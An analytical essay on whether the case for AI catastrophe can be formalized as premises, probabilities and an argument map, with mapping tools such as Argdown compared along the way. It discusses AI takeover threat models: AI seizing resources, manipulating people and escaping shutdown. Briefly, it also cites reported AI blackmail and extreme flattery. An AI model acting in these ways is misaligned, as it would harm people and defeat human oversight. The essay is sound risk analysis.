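# Can the case for catastrophic AI risk be formalized as an argument map?

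## The case for AI catastrophe, its scattered objections and what a map could do

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Some researchers think such an event is likely within their lifetimes, while others regard it as speculation. They have argued about it for about two decades, mostly in books, forum posts and podcasts. An argument map is a diagram whose nodes are claims or arguments and whose links show which ones support or attack others. The debate over AI catastrophe looks like an obvious candidate for an argument map because skeptics dispute different parts of the case.

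In the case for AI catastrophe, companies build AI systems that match and then exceed skilled people at planning, science and persuasion, and that pursue goals without step-by-step instructions. Training shapes those goals only roughly, so they differ from what people want. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and systems this capable acquire them. By the time people see that something has gone wrong, they can no longer switch the systems off or retrain them, and the systems determine the future. A four-step version of this reasoning is the first of the ten arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

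Critics object to nearly every part of that paragraph. One disputed step is from "its goals differ from ours" to "it acts against us". Bensinger (2023) defended it in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, claiming that most goals would lead a powerful system to kill everyone if it could do so easily and reliably, since people are a potential threat and use up resources. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability.) One reader replied that indifference is the natural expectation, and that a system would want people gone only if it were confident of replacing all the human work that keeps it running. Another reader doubted that intelligence brings power so easily, because engineers also need experiments, which take time, so extra thinking speeds up technology by less and less.

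Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute the claim about goals in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the best-known pessimists in the field. The three critics have a stake in the matter because they founded Mechanize, a company that ultimately aims to automate all valuable work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to natural selection, which produced a taste for ice cream that nobody could have expected. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can adjust only the genome, which holds nothing of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training resembles upbringing more than evolution, and that a child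 who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

They also deny that people get only one try at making a powerful AI safe. They see a long middle range between a helpless system and one that could take over the world (they put Microsoft somewhere in it), where developers can notice faults and fix them. They object that the theory as a whole makes no testable predictions about existing AI systems.

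Another objection is to the case's value judgment rather than its factual claims. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2023) questions how bad it would be if humans lost power to AIs. He sees no reason to draw the moral boundary around the human species. A person could accept every prediction in the case and still agree with Barnett in rejecting the word "catastrophe".

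### The search for a canonical argument

In spring 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether the argument for AI ruin had a canonical source, preferably "laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". In the exchange that followed, which Erhardt (2023) recounts in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, Yudkowsky pointed to lists of relevant considerations. Chalmers agreed that they were relevant but found "no clear central chain of reasoning" in them, and eventually suggested a formulation himself. Erhardt thought that the two had partly talked past each other. That seems right, because a list of considerations can explain why somebody believes something, but Chalmers wanted to know which claims were supposed to follow from which.

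Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, then explained why no such text existed. The real reason people expect ruin, Bensinger wrote, "isn't a crisp deductive argument" but "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", and the observations that matter most differ from person to person. He wrote out five premises and a conclusion anyway, only to organize discussion, so people could say which premise they wanted to examine. Chalmers had also asked for the canonical case for individual premises. Bensinger collected links for four of the five and called the other fairly obvious. He did not think a single canonical source existed, and he found sorting the arguments by premise somewhat arbitrary because many supported several premises.

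If Bensinger is right about how people come to this belief, refuting one line of evidence removes only part of the support for it, so believers can reasonably become only slightly less confident. Belief works this way in most empirical subjects. This also makes believers hard to argue with unless they will say roughly how much each line of evidence contributes.

Yudkowsky had run into a different difficulty a year earlier. In the preface to *AGI Ruin* (2022), his best-known statement of the case, he complained that people have different ideas of why AGI would be survivable, so each wants to hear a different "obviously key" point first, and some get angry when they don't. He gave up on finding a good order and published "a poorly organized list of individual rants". Interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the case in a few sentences and then asked the host which of several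 questions to pursue: whether and how AIs get smarter, why they would want strange things, why they would kill us, and how. A text has to present these points in a single order, whereas a diagram lets each reader start from the one that bothers them.

In *AI 8 people can do reasonable things* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called all the reasons for not having a canonical explanation excuses, given the stakes. He asked for an explanation at every level of complexity that adjusts to the premises a reader already accepts. He also noted that people kept talking about a hyperlinked map of the key arguments, but nobody had made a decent one.

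The critic Matthew Barnett had the same trouble in December 2023, when he wanted to write a thorough reply to the case and could not tell what to reply to. He wrote that his disagreements were "all over the place" and that he did not know which of them his readers would consider important. So he asked the forum for the best text, or set of texts, arguing that the probability of AI catastrophe this century is above 10 percent. He had considered a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, but its original estimate of 5 percent by 2070 made him doubt that it represented the views of the people who were most worried.

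The post lists a dozen points on which he disagrees with most effective altruists, including whether AIs would unite against humans, whether there will be a single moment when "the AGI" arrives, and whether society will sleepwalk into disaster. It also lists seven on which he sides with them against other critics. He expects AIs to have goals and become vastly more powerful than people, and he finds it highly plausible that their values will differ substantially from human ones. Two years later Barnett and colleagues still found "no standard argument to respond to". They chose the book by Yudkowsky and Soares as the closest thing to a canonical case, but complained that the two "do not cleanly lay out their premises".

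### Premises, attacks and probabilities in a small example

A missed flight is enough to show the vocabulary. Someone is due to fly this afternoon, and a friend argues as follows.

1. The two o'clock train to the airport will not run.
2. If that train does not run, she will miss her flight.
3. Therefore she will miss her flight.

Lines 1 and 2 are the premises and line 3 is the conclusion. The argument is valid, which means that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. The premises may still be false, but anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject at least one of them, and can fairly be asked which. Chalmers wanted a version of the argument for ruin that would let people ask its critics the same question.

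On an argument map, each of the three lines is a node to which other claims can attach. The railway's app lists the train as cancelled, which supports premise 1. A taxi would get her there in forty minutes, and this attacks premise 2. Then somebody points out that the app has had a fault since morning and lists every train as cancelled. This removes the reason to think the train won't run, without showing that it will. An attack like this, on the step from a reason to its conclusion, is called an undercut. The contrast between evolution and gradient descent is also an undercut. If it is correct, the history of human evolution is a poor reason to expect AIs to have bad goals, though this doesn't prove that their goals will be good.

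So far the map shows where the objections go and nothing about how much they matter. For that it needs conditional probabilities, that is, the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. Suppose the friend thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the train will not run. If it does not run, the chance of missing the flight is 60 percent; if it does, there is still a 10 percent chance, because of the queue at security. The overall probability is then

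0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

We can now measure how much each objection matters. If the taxi brings the 60 percent down to 20, the overall figure falls from 35 percent to 15. If the fault in the app brings the chance of a cancellation down from 50 percent to 20, and nothing else changes, the overall figure falls to 20 percent. The taxi is therefore the slightly stronger objection, which isn't obvious from the diagram alone.

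Refuting a premise defeats an argument without showing that its conclusion is false, since other arguments may support the same conclusion. For example, even if the train to the airport is certain to run, there may still be a 10 percent chance of missing the flight for other reasons. Judging by the list from AI Impacts, there are at least ten arguments for AI catastrophe, so a map of one can show at most how well that argument holds up.

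### Five tests of a tractable dispute

A formal tool makes the dispute over AI catastrophe more tractable if it helps a reader locate an objection, link it to its replies, assess its effect on the conclusion, compare it across people, and update it on new evidence.

Locating an objection means attaching it to a particular claim or step that two people working separately would both choose. The point about laboratory experiments is easy to locate because it belongs on the step from intelligence to power. Other objections are harder. One reader of Bensinger objected to his central term, "STEM-level AGI", which he had defined by human-level reasoning in the hard sciences. The reader asked whether that meant the level of one human or of all humanity, and if one, at which percentile. Bensinger tentatively suggested the top 5 percent of Americans with doctorates in those fields. An unclear term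 affects every premise that contains it, so it is not clear where on a map this objection should go.

Readers should also be able to go from an objection to the best reply, and from there to the answer to that reply. For example, one objection to the claim that people get only one try is that AI may improve slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy about captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once grown, however long they take to grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that language models, unlike dragons, exist, and that developers made each generation more controllable by finding and patching problems. The two sides of this exchange were published separately, the analogy in an online appendix to a book and the answer on a company's website.

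In conversation, people most often misjudge how an objection affects the conclusion, according to Mowshowitz in *AI 8 people can do reasonable things*. Listeners ask for a concrete story of how AI could kill everyone, find one step they do not believe, and stop worrying. Believers can make the opposite mistake and treat every objection as minor because the conclusion has plenty of other support. Either reaction may be justified in a given case. To find out, someone has to estimate the probability of catastrophe if the objection succeeded.

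Comparing people's views matters because they can reach the same verdict and still disagree deeply. Barnett and a critic who thinks AI will never be strong enough to take over both reject the standard case, yet Barnett would side with the pessimists on how strong AI will become. Even careful people can also misunderstand each other. In a comment on Barnett's post, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that people who care most about the distant future would want to delay AI until another year of waiting lowered the probability of doom by only 0.01 to 0.1 percent. Barnett took this figure to be the risk that would remain after the delay. Greenblatt had to explain and reword his comment before Barnett saw that they had been discussing different quantities. The confusion would probably not have arisen if both had been filling in the same labelled box.

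As for new evidence, the two sides of the dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book draw opposite conclusions from the same incidents. The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and extreme flattery by ChatGPT after an update, as behaviour to be expected from systems with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues consider all six distinctly human and count them as evidence for human-like drives. This is hard to reconcile with their charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, because evidence for a rival theory counts against this one. Neither side said in advance how probable such behaviour would be on each view. A tool passes the last test if it makes both sides write down those probabilities before the next incident.

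## Writing the case as premises and a conclusion

Philosophers have a standard method for what Chalmers asked for, called reconstructing the argument, in which they rewrite informal reasoning as numbered premises and a conclusion. They choose the conclusion and list the premises the author states. Then they add any premise the argument needs but the author left out, test whether the result is valid, and check that each term keeps one meaning throughout. They often find a fault at a late step and have to return to an earlier one.

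### The steps applied to a short argument

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon condensed the standard case for AI catastrophe into two premises to criticize it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) defends the case against their criticism and reports their version, which is roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
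2. A system with any level of intelligence can have any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The conclusion is weak because any probability above zero counts as a risk. Someone who puts catastrophe at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 95 percent can both accept it. Häggström's own estimate is around 10 percent for the next hundred years. A stronger conclusion needs stronger premises. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* is a forum post by someone who puts the probability of doom at 2 to 20 percent. It classes as weak the arguments that start from the claim that AGI will be powerful and powerful systems can do unpredictable things. Such arguments may well establish that there is some risk, but they can't establish that ruin is likely.

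A vague conclusion causes trouble later. The essay *Varieties of Doom* describes a debating move in which someone gets an opponent to grant a 5 percent chance of "doom" and then demands a ban on research. "Doom" covers several outcomes that would come about in different ways, and a ban might make sense for only some of them. For comparison, the essay describes a person in 1900 who gives a 20 percent chance of doom from the greenhouse effect and still sees no reason to ban industrial machinery.

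Listing the stated premises was easy here because Müller and Cannon had already done it. It is much harder with a book. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies, and that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story. One reader replied, in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor makes the arguments look worse without making them less relevant. Reconstructing the arguments can test this reply, because it involves removing the metaphors, writing down whatever claims remain, and checking whether they support the conclusion.

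Premises 1 and 2 do not entail the conclusion, because a system that nobody can control and that could have any goal might have a harmless one. The argument needs a further premise, for instance that some of the goals such a system might realistically have would lead it to destroy humanity. Häggström gives grounds for this premise by appealing to instrumental convergence, the thesis that self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources are useful for almost any final goal. Authors often leave premises unstated because they take them for granted, but this one is among the most disputed in the debate. The usual rule is to add the weakest premise that makes the argument valid, since a stronger one would be easier to refute and the author never asserted it.

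Müller and Cannon's own objection is that "intelligence" means different things in premises 1 and 2. In premise 1, they argue, it means general intelligence, a collection of abilities in which a superintelligent system would far exceed people. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. A system that far exceeds people in general intelligence would also be better at ethics. If someone had given it the goal of making paperclips, the stock example in this literature, it would realize that killing everyone to make them is wrong, and it would change its goal. Müller and Cannon tried using a single sense in both premises and tentatively concluded that neither sense would save the argument.

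Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paperclip maximizer can think about ethics as well as anyone, but when it considers adopting another goal, it has to judge the change by its current goal, and switching to preserving ecosystems would normally mean fewer paperclips. It would switch only in unusual circumstances, for example if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched and promised to make a huge number of them if it did.

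Häggström admits an exception. If there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them, then the paperclip maximizer would give up its goal, unless those truths favoured making paperclips. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold but cannot rule it out, so he treats the possibility as lowering the probability of catastrophe. His conclusion still stands, because he claims only that there is a risk.

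The reply seems to remove the double meaning. A system would be hard to control because of its ability to achieve goals, so premise 1 is about as plausible in the instrumental sense as in the general one. The rest of the objection, that very intelligent agents end up with good goals, is an ordinary objection to premise 2.

### Three longer versions

Bensinger's five premises in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* are about AI that can reason at a human level in the hard sciences. In shortened form they are:

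1. By default, such systems will want to kill everyone if they can, provided they understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake.
2. By default, they will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. By default, developers will make early systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) or in global coordination are very unlikely to come in time, then, given premises 1 to 3, early systems will very likely kill everyone.
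5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

The conclusion is that early systems will very likely kill everyone. Premise 4 makes the argument valid. Without it, a reader could accept the other premises and still ask why three claims about what happens by default and one pessimistic forecast lead to that conclusion. Premise 4 is also open to doubt. Suppose that "by default" and "very likely" both mean a probability of 90 percent. The claims in premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 could then each fail in a different tenth of the possible cases, so that all four hold together in only 60 percent, which few people would call very likely.

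Grace (2022) outlined the case in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to look for flaws in it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In her outline, any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, and the outcomes that goal-directed systems pursue will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

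The most serious gap Grace identifies is in the term "goal-directed". Companies have good reason to want AI that carries out an objective without close supervision. But most goals become deadly only in a system that maximizes utility, one that always picks whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences and so has a reason to seize every useful resource. Grace describes a world full of less single-minded AIs. Some try to make Walmart profitable and are good at planning and forecasting, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because nobody designed them to do that. If the market rewards systems like these, the reasons to expect goal-directed AI are reasons to expect something fairly safe. Müller and Cannon alleged the same fault in the word "intelligence". Grace's version is harder to repair, because a definition can't settle which kind of goal-directedness training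 will produce.

Grace also asks how close an AI's values need to be to human ones, since people's values differ from each other and a small difference may be tolerable. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile: a future designed without any regard for boredom might consist of one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face either, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A defender of the case for risk can reply that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a powerful optimizer would look for the state of the world that scores highest by its values, and small errors in those values may matter much more in that search.

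The philosopher Leonard Dung wrote a version in which every step follows strictly. An AI disempowers humanity, in this version, if humanity can permanently no longer determine its own future. Extinction counts, and so would a position like that of chimpanzees, whose lives depend on human plans they cannot influence. Slightly shortened, the argument is:

1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
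2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, it will do so.
3. If it does so, some of that AI will be misaligned, with goals its designers did not intend.
4. If there is misaligned AI with this capability, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If some of it tries, humanity will permanently lose control of its own future by 2100.

It follows that humanity will lose control of its own future by 2100. The argument is valid because each "if" clause repeats the end of the previous line. Premise 5 is true by definition, because Leonard Dung counts an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if its attempt would succeed. This makes premise 1 hard to establish, since it requires showing that a future AI would succeed against humanity if it tried, not just that it would have some chance.

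Of the three versions, only Leonard Dung's includes premises about whether anyone will build the dangerous AI. Grace begins each of her claims with "if", and Bensinger writes about early systems regardless of when they arrive. Someone who thinks deep learning lacks some essential ingredient of intelligence could therefore accept everything in Grace's and Bensinger's versions, but would have to reject Dung's premise 1.

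### The lower bound on the conclusion

Leonard Dung invites readers to put their own probabilities on the premises. Because the argument is valid, the probability that all the premises are true together is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. In every possible future where all the premises are true, the conclusion is true as well. The conclusion may also be true in some futures where a premise is false. So

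P(conclusion) = P(all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(conclusion, if some premise is false).

The second part of the sum cannot be negative. Suppose a reader gives the premises a joint probability of 30 percent, and sees a 10 percent chance that humanity loses control of its future some other way if at least one premise is false. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

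Leonard Dung discusses the objection that a nuclear war might halt technological progress, and he tells readers to lower their confidence in premise 1 accordingly. But a nuclear war that killed everyone would make premise 1 false and the conclusion true, since extinction counts as disempowerment and the numbered conclusion does not mention AI. To get a lower bound on the probability of AI catastrophe in particular, one would need to add "because of AI" to the conclusion and to premise 5.

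A critic who makes a premise less probable lowers the bound, but the rest of the sum may still be large. An invalid argument gives no such bound. Before anyone added the missing premise to Müller and Cannon's version, a reader could have been certain of both premises and still assigned the conclusion any probability.

Readers who cannot say how the premises depend on each other can still get a rough lower bound on the probability that all of them are true by adding up their doubts about each one and subtracting the total from 100 percent. With five premises at 90 percent each, the doubts add up to 50 percent, so the probability that all five are true is at least 50 percent. At 80 percent each, the doubts add up to 100 percent and the lower bound is zero. The conclusion of Bensinger's version is that ruin is very likely, so the method gives a lower bound on the probability that this claim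 is true, not the probability of ruin.

### Where the objection from gradual progress belongs

People who object that AI progress will be gradual usually mean both that there will be no sudden jump to overwhelming power and that people will use the extra time to find and correct faults in systems still too weak to take over. Barnett and colleagues make both claims. The two claims belong at different points in the argument, and those points vary between versions of it.

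| Version | What slow progress attacks on its own | What correction of faults attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon | No premise | Premise 1: people would be unable to control superintelligent AI |
| Bensinger | Premise 3: early systems will be able to kill everyone | Premise 5: breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time |
| Grace | No premise, only one of two reasons for the last claim | The claim that the systems' goals will be bad |
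| Leonard Dung | No premise, unless it delays such AI beyond 2100 | Premise 3: some of the AI will be misaligned |

Slow progress weakens Bensinger's version most because of how he defines "early". A system is early if someone builds it in the five years after a developer correctly recognizes that it could build human-level scientific AI within a year. If no system from those five years could kill everyone, premise 3 is false. Bensinger agrees that time matters a great deal, and writes that with decades instead of months or years, people could try things, fail and learn. But his conclusion doesn't cover a catastrophe in the twelfth year, which would be just as bad.

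Grace gives two reasons why AIs with bad goals would make the future bad. The AIs might destroy humanity rapidly, or they might slowly accumulate power and resources until they control everything. Either reason is enough, so an objector who proves that progress will be slow rules out only the first.

Leonard Dung states that his premise 1 does not require an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI at increasing speed. A better objection to his version is that developers will correct faults in their systems. But he defends premise 3 partly by arguing that alignment is technically hard and partly by arguing that many different actors might build powerful AI. A single misaligned system with the necessary capability would make the premise true, so the objection would fail if one careless developer built such a system, even if careful developers corrected every fault in theirs.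 Visible faults might also frighten governments into stopping the technology, which would count against premise 2.

In three of the four versions, then, slow progress alone does not refute any premise. Critics who stress the speed of AI progress would do better to argue about what people will learn in the meantime.

### Objections as numbered arguments

Critics' arguments can go through the same procedure. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three, found mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews. They aimed for a plausible line of thought and did not attribute any reconstruction in full to a particular person. This is sensible, but it lets any critic deny holding the reconstructed argument.

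The Distraction Argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns the attention of companies and legislators to the future. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion is that it does distract from that harm. Swoboda and colleagues examined the alleged effects and found most of them poorly supported. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They also pointed out that more money could fund work on present harms.

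The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the premise that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, ignorance and malice. It concludes that there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover, because people can reduce the danger by reducing those failings, which they have other reasons to do. The problem is the word "frailty". Several groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If this doesn't count as frailty, the premise is false. If it does, then every harm from technology comes from frailty, and the premise is trivial and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

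These two arguments have conclusions about attention and money. A person could accept both and still believe every premise in the arguments of Bensinger, Grace and Leonard Dung, perhaps expecting catastrophe because people will not overcome their failings. The two arguments belong on a map of what society should do about AI catastrophe, since they do not bear on any premise in the case for expecting it.

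The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument bears on the forecast. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, give it control of resources, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons, and lose the ability to switch it off. They could intervene at each of these points and so prevent the catastrophe. Steven Pinker's version is the shortest: if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, "don't build one". The argument counts against Leonard Dung's premise 2. Its point about switching the system off also counts against his premise 1, because an AI that people could always switch off would not be capable of disempowering them.

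Swoboda and colleagues see little promise in the checkpoints that come after the superintelligence exists. They expect it to be able to get resources without anyone's consent, by earning money on financial markets and manipulating people. The argument's conclusion is also only that people *can* prevent the catastrophe. Showing that there will be no catastrophe requires the further premise that people *will* intervene at one of the checkpoints. Leonard Dung denies that they will intervene at the decision to build, because of commercial incentives and the difficulty of coordinating.

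### When a premise falls

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn complained that the field of AI alignment would continue to exist "regardless of how well you criticize any one part of it", and took this as evidence that something was wrong with how the field reasons. The complaint comes from a comment quoted in *How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong* (LW is LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place). 1a3orn later wrote an essay called *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*, which SE Gyges recommends in *Against Doom & Pause AI* for making a good case that having many arguments is not in itself a merit.

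SE Gyges also accuses believers in inevitable doom of evasion. Before 2022, discussions of AI risk were often about a program in someone's basement that improves itself explosively. Modern AI needs far too much hardware and electricity for that, and language models have turned out to learn human values fairly easily. The believers have not changed their position, and SE Gyges infers that it was never based on the evidence and that "the goalposts will always move".

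One reader answered 1a3orn's original comment by saying that people on the forum are unusually open to criticism, especially of one small part at a time. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint, which was about the structure of the case. Suppose there are two independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 20 percent. The probability of catastrophe by at least one route is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, or 36 percent. If a critic completely refutes one route, the probability falls to 20 percent. A believer who lowers their estimate to 20 percent and points to the other route is reasoning correctly, even though the critic may feel that the case has changed shape. The believer is evading the criticism if they stay at 36 percent, bring in a new route only because the old one failed, or quietly change what "doom" means.

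To tell the two apart, we need to know which supports a believer relied on beforehand and how far the believer's confidence fell. Some evidence on the first point favours the believers. Grace set out the rapid and gradual routes side by side in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, so nobody invented the gradual route to get around the objection that chatbots use a lot of electricity. There is very little evidence either way on the second point. SE Gyges is right that anyone who relied on the basement story should now be less worried, but few believers had written down how much of their confidence depended on it, and other news may have raised their confidence again.

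The point about human values is harder to judge. Bensinger's premise 2 is about what an AI values, and a model can know what people value without valuing it too, so that knowledge doesn't contradict the premise as he worded it. But he wrote it in 2023, when chatbots already understood people fairly well, so we can't tell from his wording whether believers had earlier expected that they wouldn't.

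The case may also look unbeatable because of who stays in the debate. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quoted a model of this by the economist Philip Trammell. People hear a long argument in rounds and leave when a step fails to convince them. If each step seems plausible to most listeners, skeptics leave at random steps. Believers notice that any one skeptic's reason looks mistaken to almost everyone who knows the reply, and they feel very secure, whether or not the conclusion is true. Raemon, a forum member, objected in the comments that reading the critics over four years had been informative, because many of them did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that this counts for something, but thought the selection so strong that arguments alone can give only limited evidence.

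Numbered premises can partly correct for people who stop evaluating the argument early. Leonard Dung's premises 2 to 5 are conditional, so a person who rejects premise 1 can still estimate how likely misaligned AI would be if humanity did build systems that powerful. If everyone gave a figure for all five premises, people who normally stop at premise 1 would have to judge the other four, and people who accept the argument would learn whether those who stopped early found the later premises convincing.

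## Mapping software, shared notations and existing maps of AI risk

A numbered list works for five premises and a few objections, but readers lose track of the argument once the objections have replies and the replies have answers. Several groups have written software to help. The programs differ mainly in what they store about each claim and each link between claims.

### Kialo, Argdown and the Argument Interchange Format

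Kialo is a debate website that structures each discussion as a tree. A user posts a thesis, and every later claim supports or opposes exactly one earlier claim. Researchers who study online argument often use these debates as data. *GraphNLI* (2022), which predicts whether a reply supports or attacks its parent, used 1,560 discussions from a January 2020 copy of the site. The dataset in *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021) has 47,219 claims on 741 topics, or about 64 per topic.

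Users can also vote, from 0 to 4, on how much impact a claim has on the claim directly above it. According to Kialo's *About Voting*, impact combines how true a claim is with how relevant it is. A single number for both is quick to give but hard to interpret. If the claim "chatbots still make silly mistakes" gets a 1 as an objection to the case for AI catastrophe, the voters may think it is false, or true but irrelevant. Its author can't tell from the score whether to look for better evidence or a better argument.

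Argdown is a plain-text notation that separates these two faults, because an objection can attach to a premise, to the conclusion or to the step between them. The user types claims and arguments into a text file, and the program draws the map. DebateLab, a group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, funds its development, and Argdown reached version 2.0 in December 2025. Argunet, an older desktop editor used to map the climate engineering debate, also maps arguments at the level of premises.

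Argdown's strict mode distinguishes contradictions from counterarguments, which its looser default mode treats alike. *The Syntax*, Argdown's manual, gives the example of one person who calls a suit too expensive and another who calls it cheap. They contradict each other, but neither gives a reason. A third person gives an argument by saying that the suit costs more than their car. A map of AI risk needs this distinction because critics often deny a premise in one sentence and argue against it somewhere else.

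The Argument Interchange Format is a standard for moving argument maps between programs. *Towards an argument interchange format* (Chesñevar et al., 2006) offered it as a draft for others to develop. The Argumentation Research Group (2011) at the University of Dundee, which published its own specification, describes the format as a meeting point for people who write translations between tools. Ten programs would need 90 converters to translate directly into one another, but only 20 to translate into and out of a shared format.

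*On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* (2017) describes the format's two main kinds of node. Information nodes contain claims, and scheme nodes contain the relations between them, which can be inferences, conflicts or preferences. Because an inference is itself a node, a conflict can point at it, and this is how the format represents an undercut. The format doesn't record whether anybody found the argument convincing. *TRACE* (2026) criticizes the format mainly for this omission and proposes a different one for AI agents, with added fields for how an argument was judged.

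### One objection to two routes

Katja Grace's outline of the case has two routes from bad goals to a bad future, a rapid takeover and a slow accumulation of power. Here is a simplified version in Argdown, with one objection to the shared premise and one undercut.

```
[Lost control]: People will permanently lose control
of the future to AI.

[Bad goals]: Many powerful AI systems will have goals
that are bad for people.

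<Rapid takeover>

(1) [Bad goals]
(2) If many do, some of them will seize control
    suddenly and keep it.
----
(3) [Lost control]

<Slow takeover>

(1) [Bad goals]
(2) If many do, they will gather wealth and influence
    until they control everything for good.
----
(3) [Lost control]

<Correction>: Developers will find and remove bad goals
while AI systems are still weak.
    -> [Bad goals]

<Lesson of evolution>: Natural selection gave people tastes
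that nobody could have predicted, so training will
give AI goals that nobody wants.
    +> [Bad goals]
    <_ <Different process>

<Different process>: Training adjusts every connection
in a network. Natural selection adjusts only the genome.
```

Square brackets enclose the title of a statement, and angle brackets enclose the title of an argument. The row of hyphens separates the premises from the conclusion. The sign `->` means "attacks", `+>` means "supports", and `<_` means that the argument following the sign undercuts the argument it is listed under.

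The premise about bad goals and the objection to it about correcting faults each appear once. Both takeover arguments use that premise by its title, so the program applies the objection to both. In a pure tree, each claim has only one parent, so the premise would have to appear under both the rapid route and the slow one, with a copy of the objection beneath each. If a premise has twenty replies and ten arguments depend on it, the tree needs two hundred boxes for those replies, while the graph needs twenty. The copies can also become inconsistent, because somebody may answer the objection in one place and not in the other.

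Kialo partly addresses the problem of repeated claims by letting users link one claim in several places. According to Kialo's *Moving/Linking a Claim*, an edit in one place appears in all of them. The site also lists possible duplicates as a user types, but it finds them by similar wording, and Kialo's *Avoiding Duplicate Claims* warns that the list is incomplete. Debate trees generated by language models also repeat claims. In one such tree about superintelligence, the claim that fossil fuel and drug companies have put profit before safety appears at least three times, each time in different words.

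Sharing a premise carries a different risk, because the two arguments may need slightly different premises. The slow route needs many systems with bad goals. The rapid route could start from one, so its defender would do better to claim only that at least one powerful system will have them. If careful developers corrected most systems, that would then block the slow route but not the rapid one. Merging the two premises hides this difference, and Argdown won't flag the mistake. It treats statements with the same title as equivalent without checking that they are, and it also accepts relations that contradict each other.

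### The maps that exist

The most useful public collection is AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart. It sets out ten arguments in 33 numbered lines, with twenty selected counterarguments. Most entries also name people who probably endorse the argument, and Young gives each attribution an 80 percent chance of being correct. The page last changed in August 2024.

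The list attaches counterarguments to whole arguments, so the reader has to work out which premise each one targets. For example, the "second species" argument is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, and AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to ours, so AI will dominate humans. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them, which counts against the premise that superior abilities bring dominance. Another is that most colonized countries eventually gained independence, which is compatible with AI dominating humans and counts only against that dominance being permanent or deadly. The list presents the two together, with no reply to either.

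AI Impacts also warns that the ten arguments often describe the same scenario in different terms. This overlap greatly affects any total probability. Ten arguments that each gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would give a total of about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if they described independent routes, but 10 percent if they all described the same route. One reader made a similar point in a comment on the list, and another wrote that none of the ten arguments explained that reader's own worry about AI.

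On a companion page, *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, AI Impacts comes closer to judging the arguments. It calls an earlier form of the second species argument "somewhat suggestive" but apparently invalid. These verdicts are helpful, but they cover only three of the arguments, and the page has a notice that it may be incoherent.

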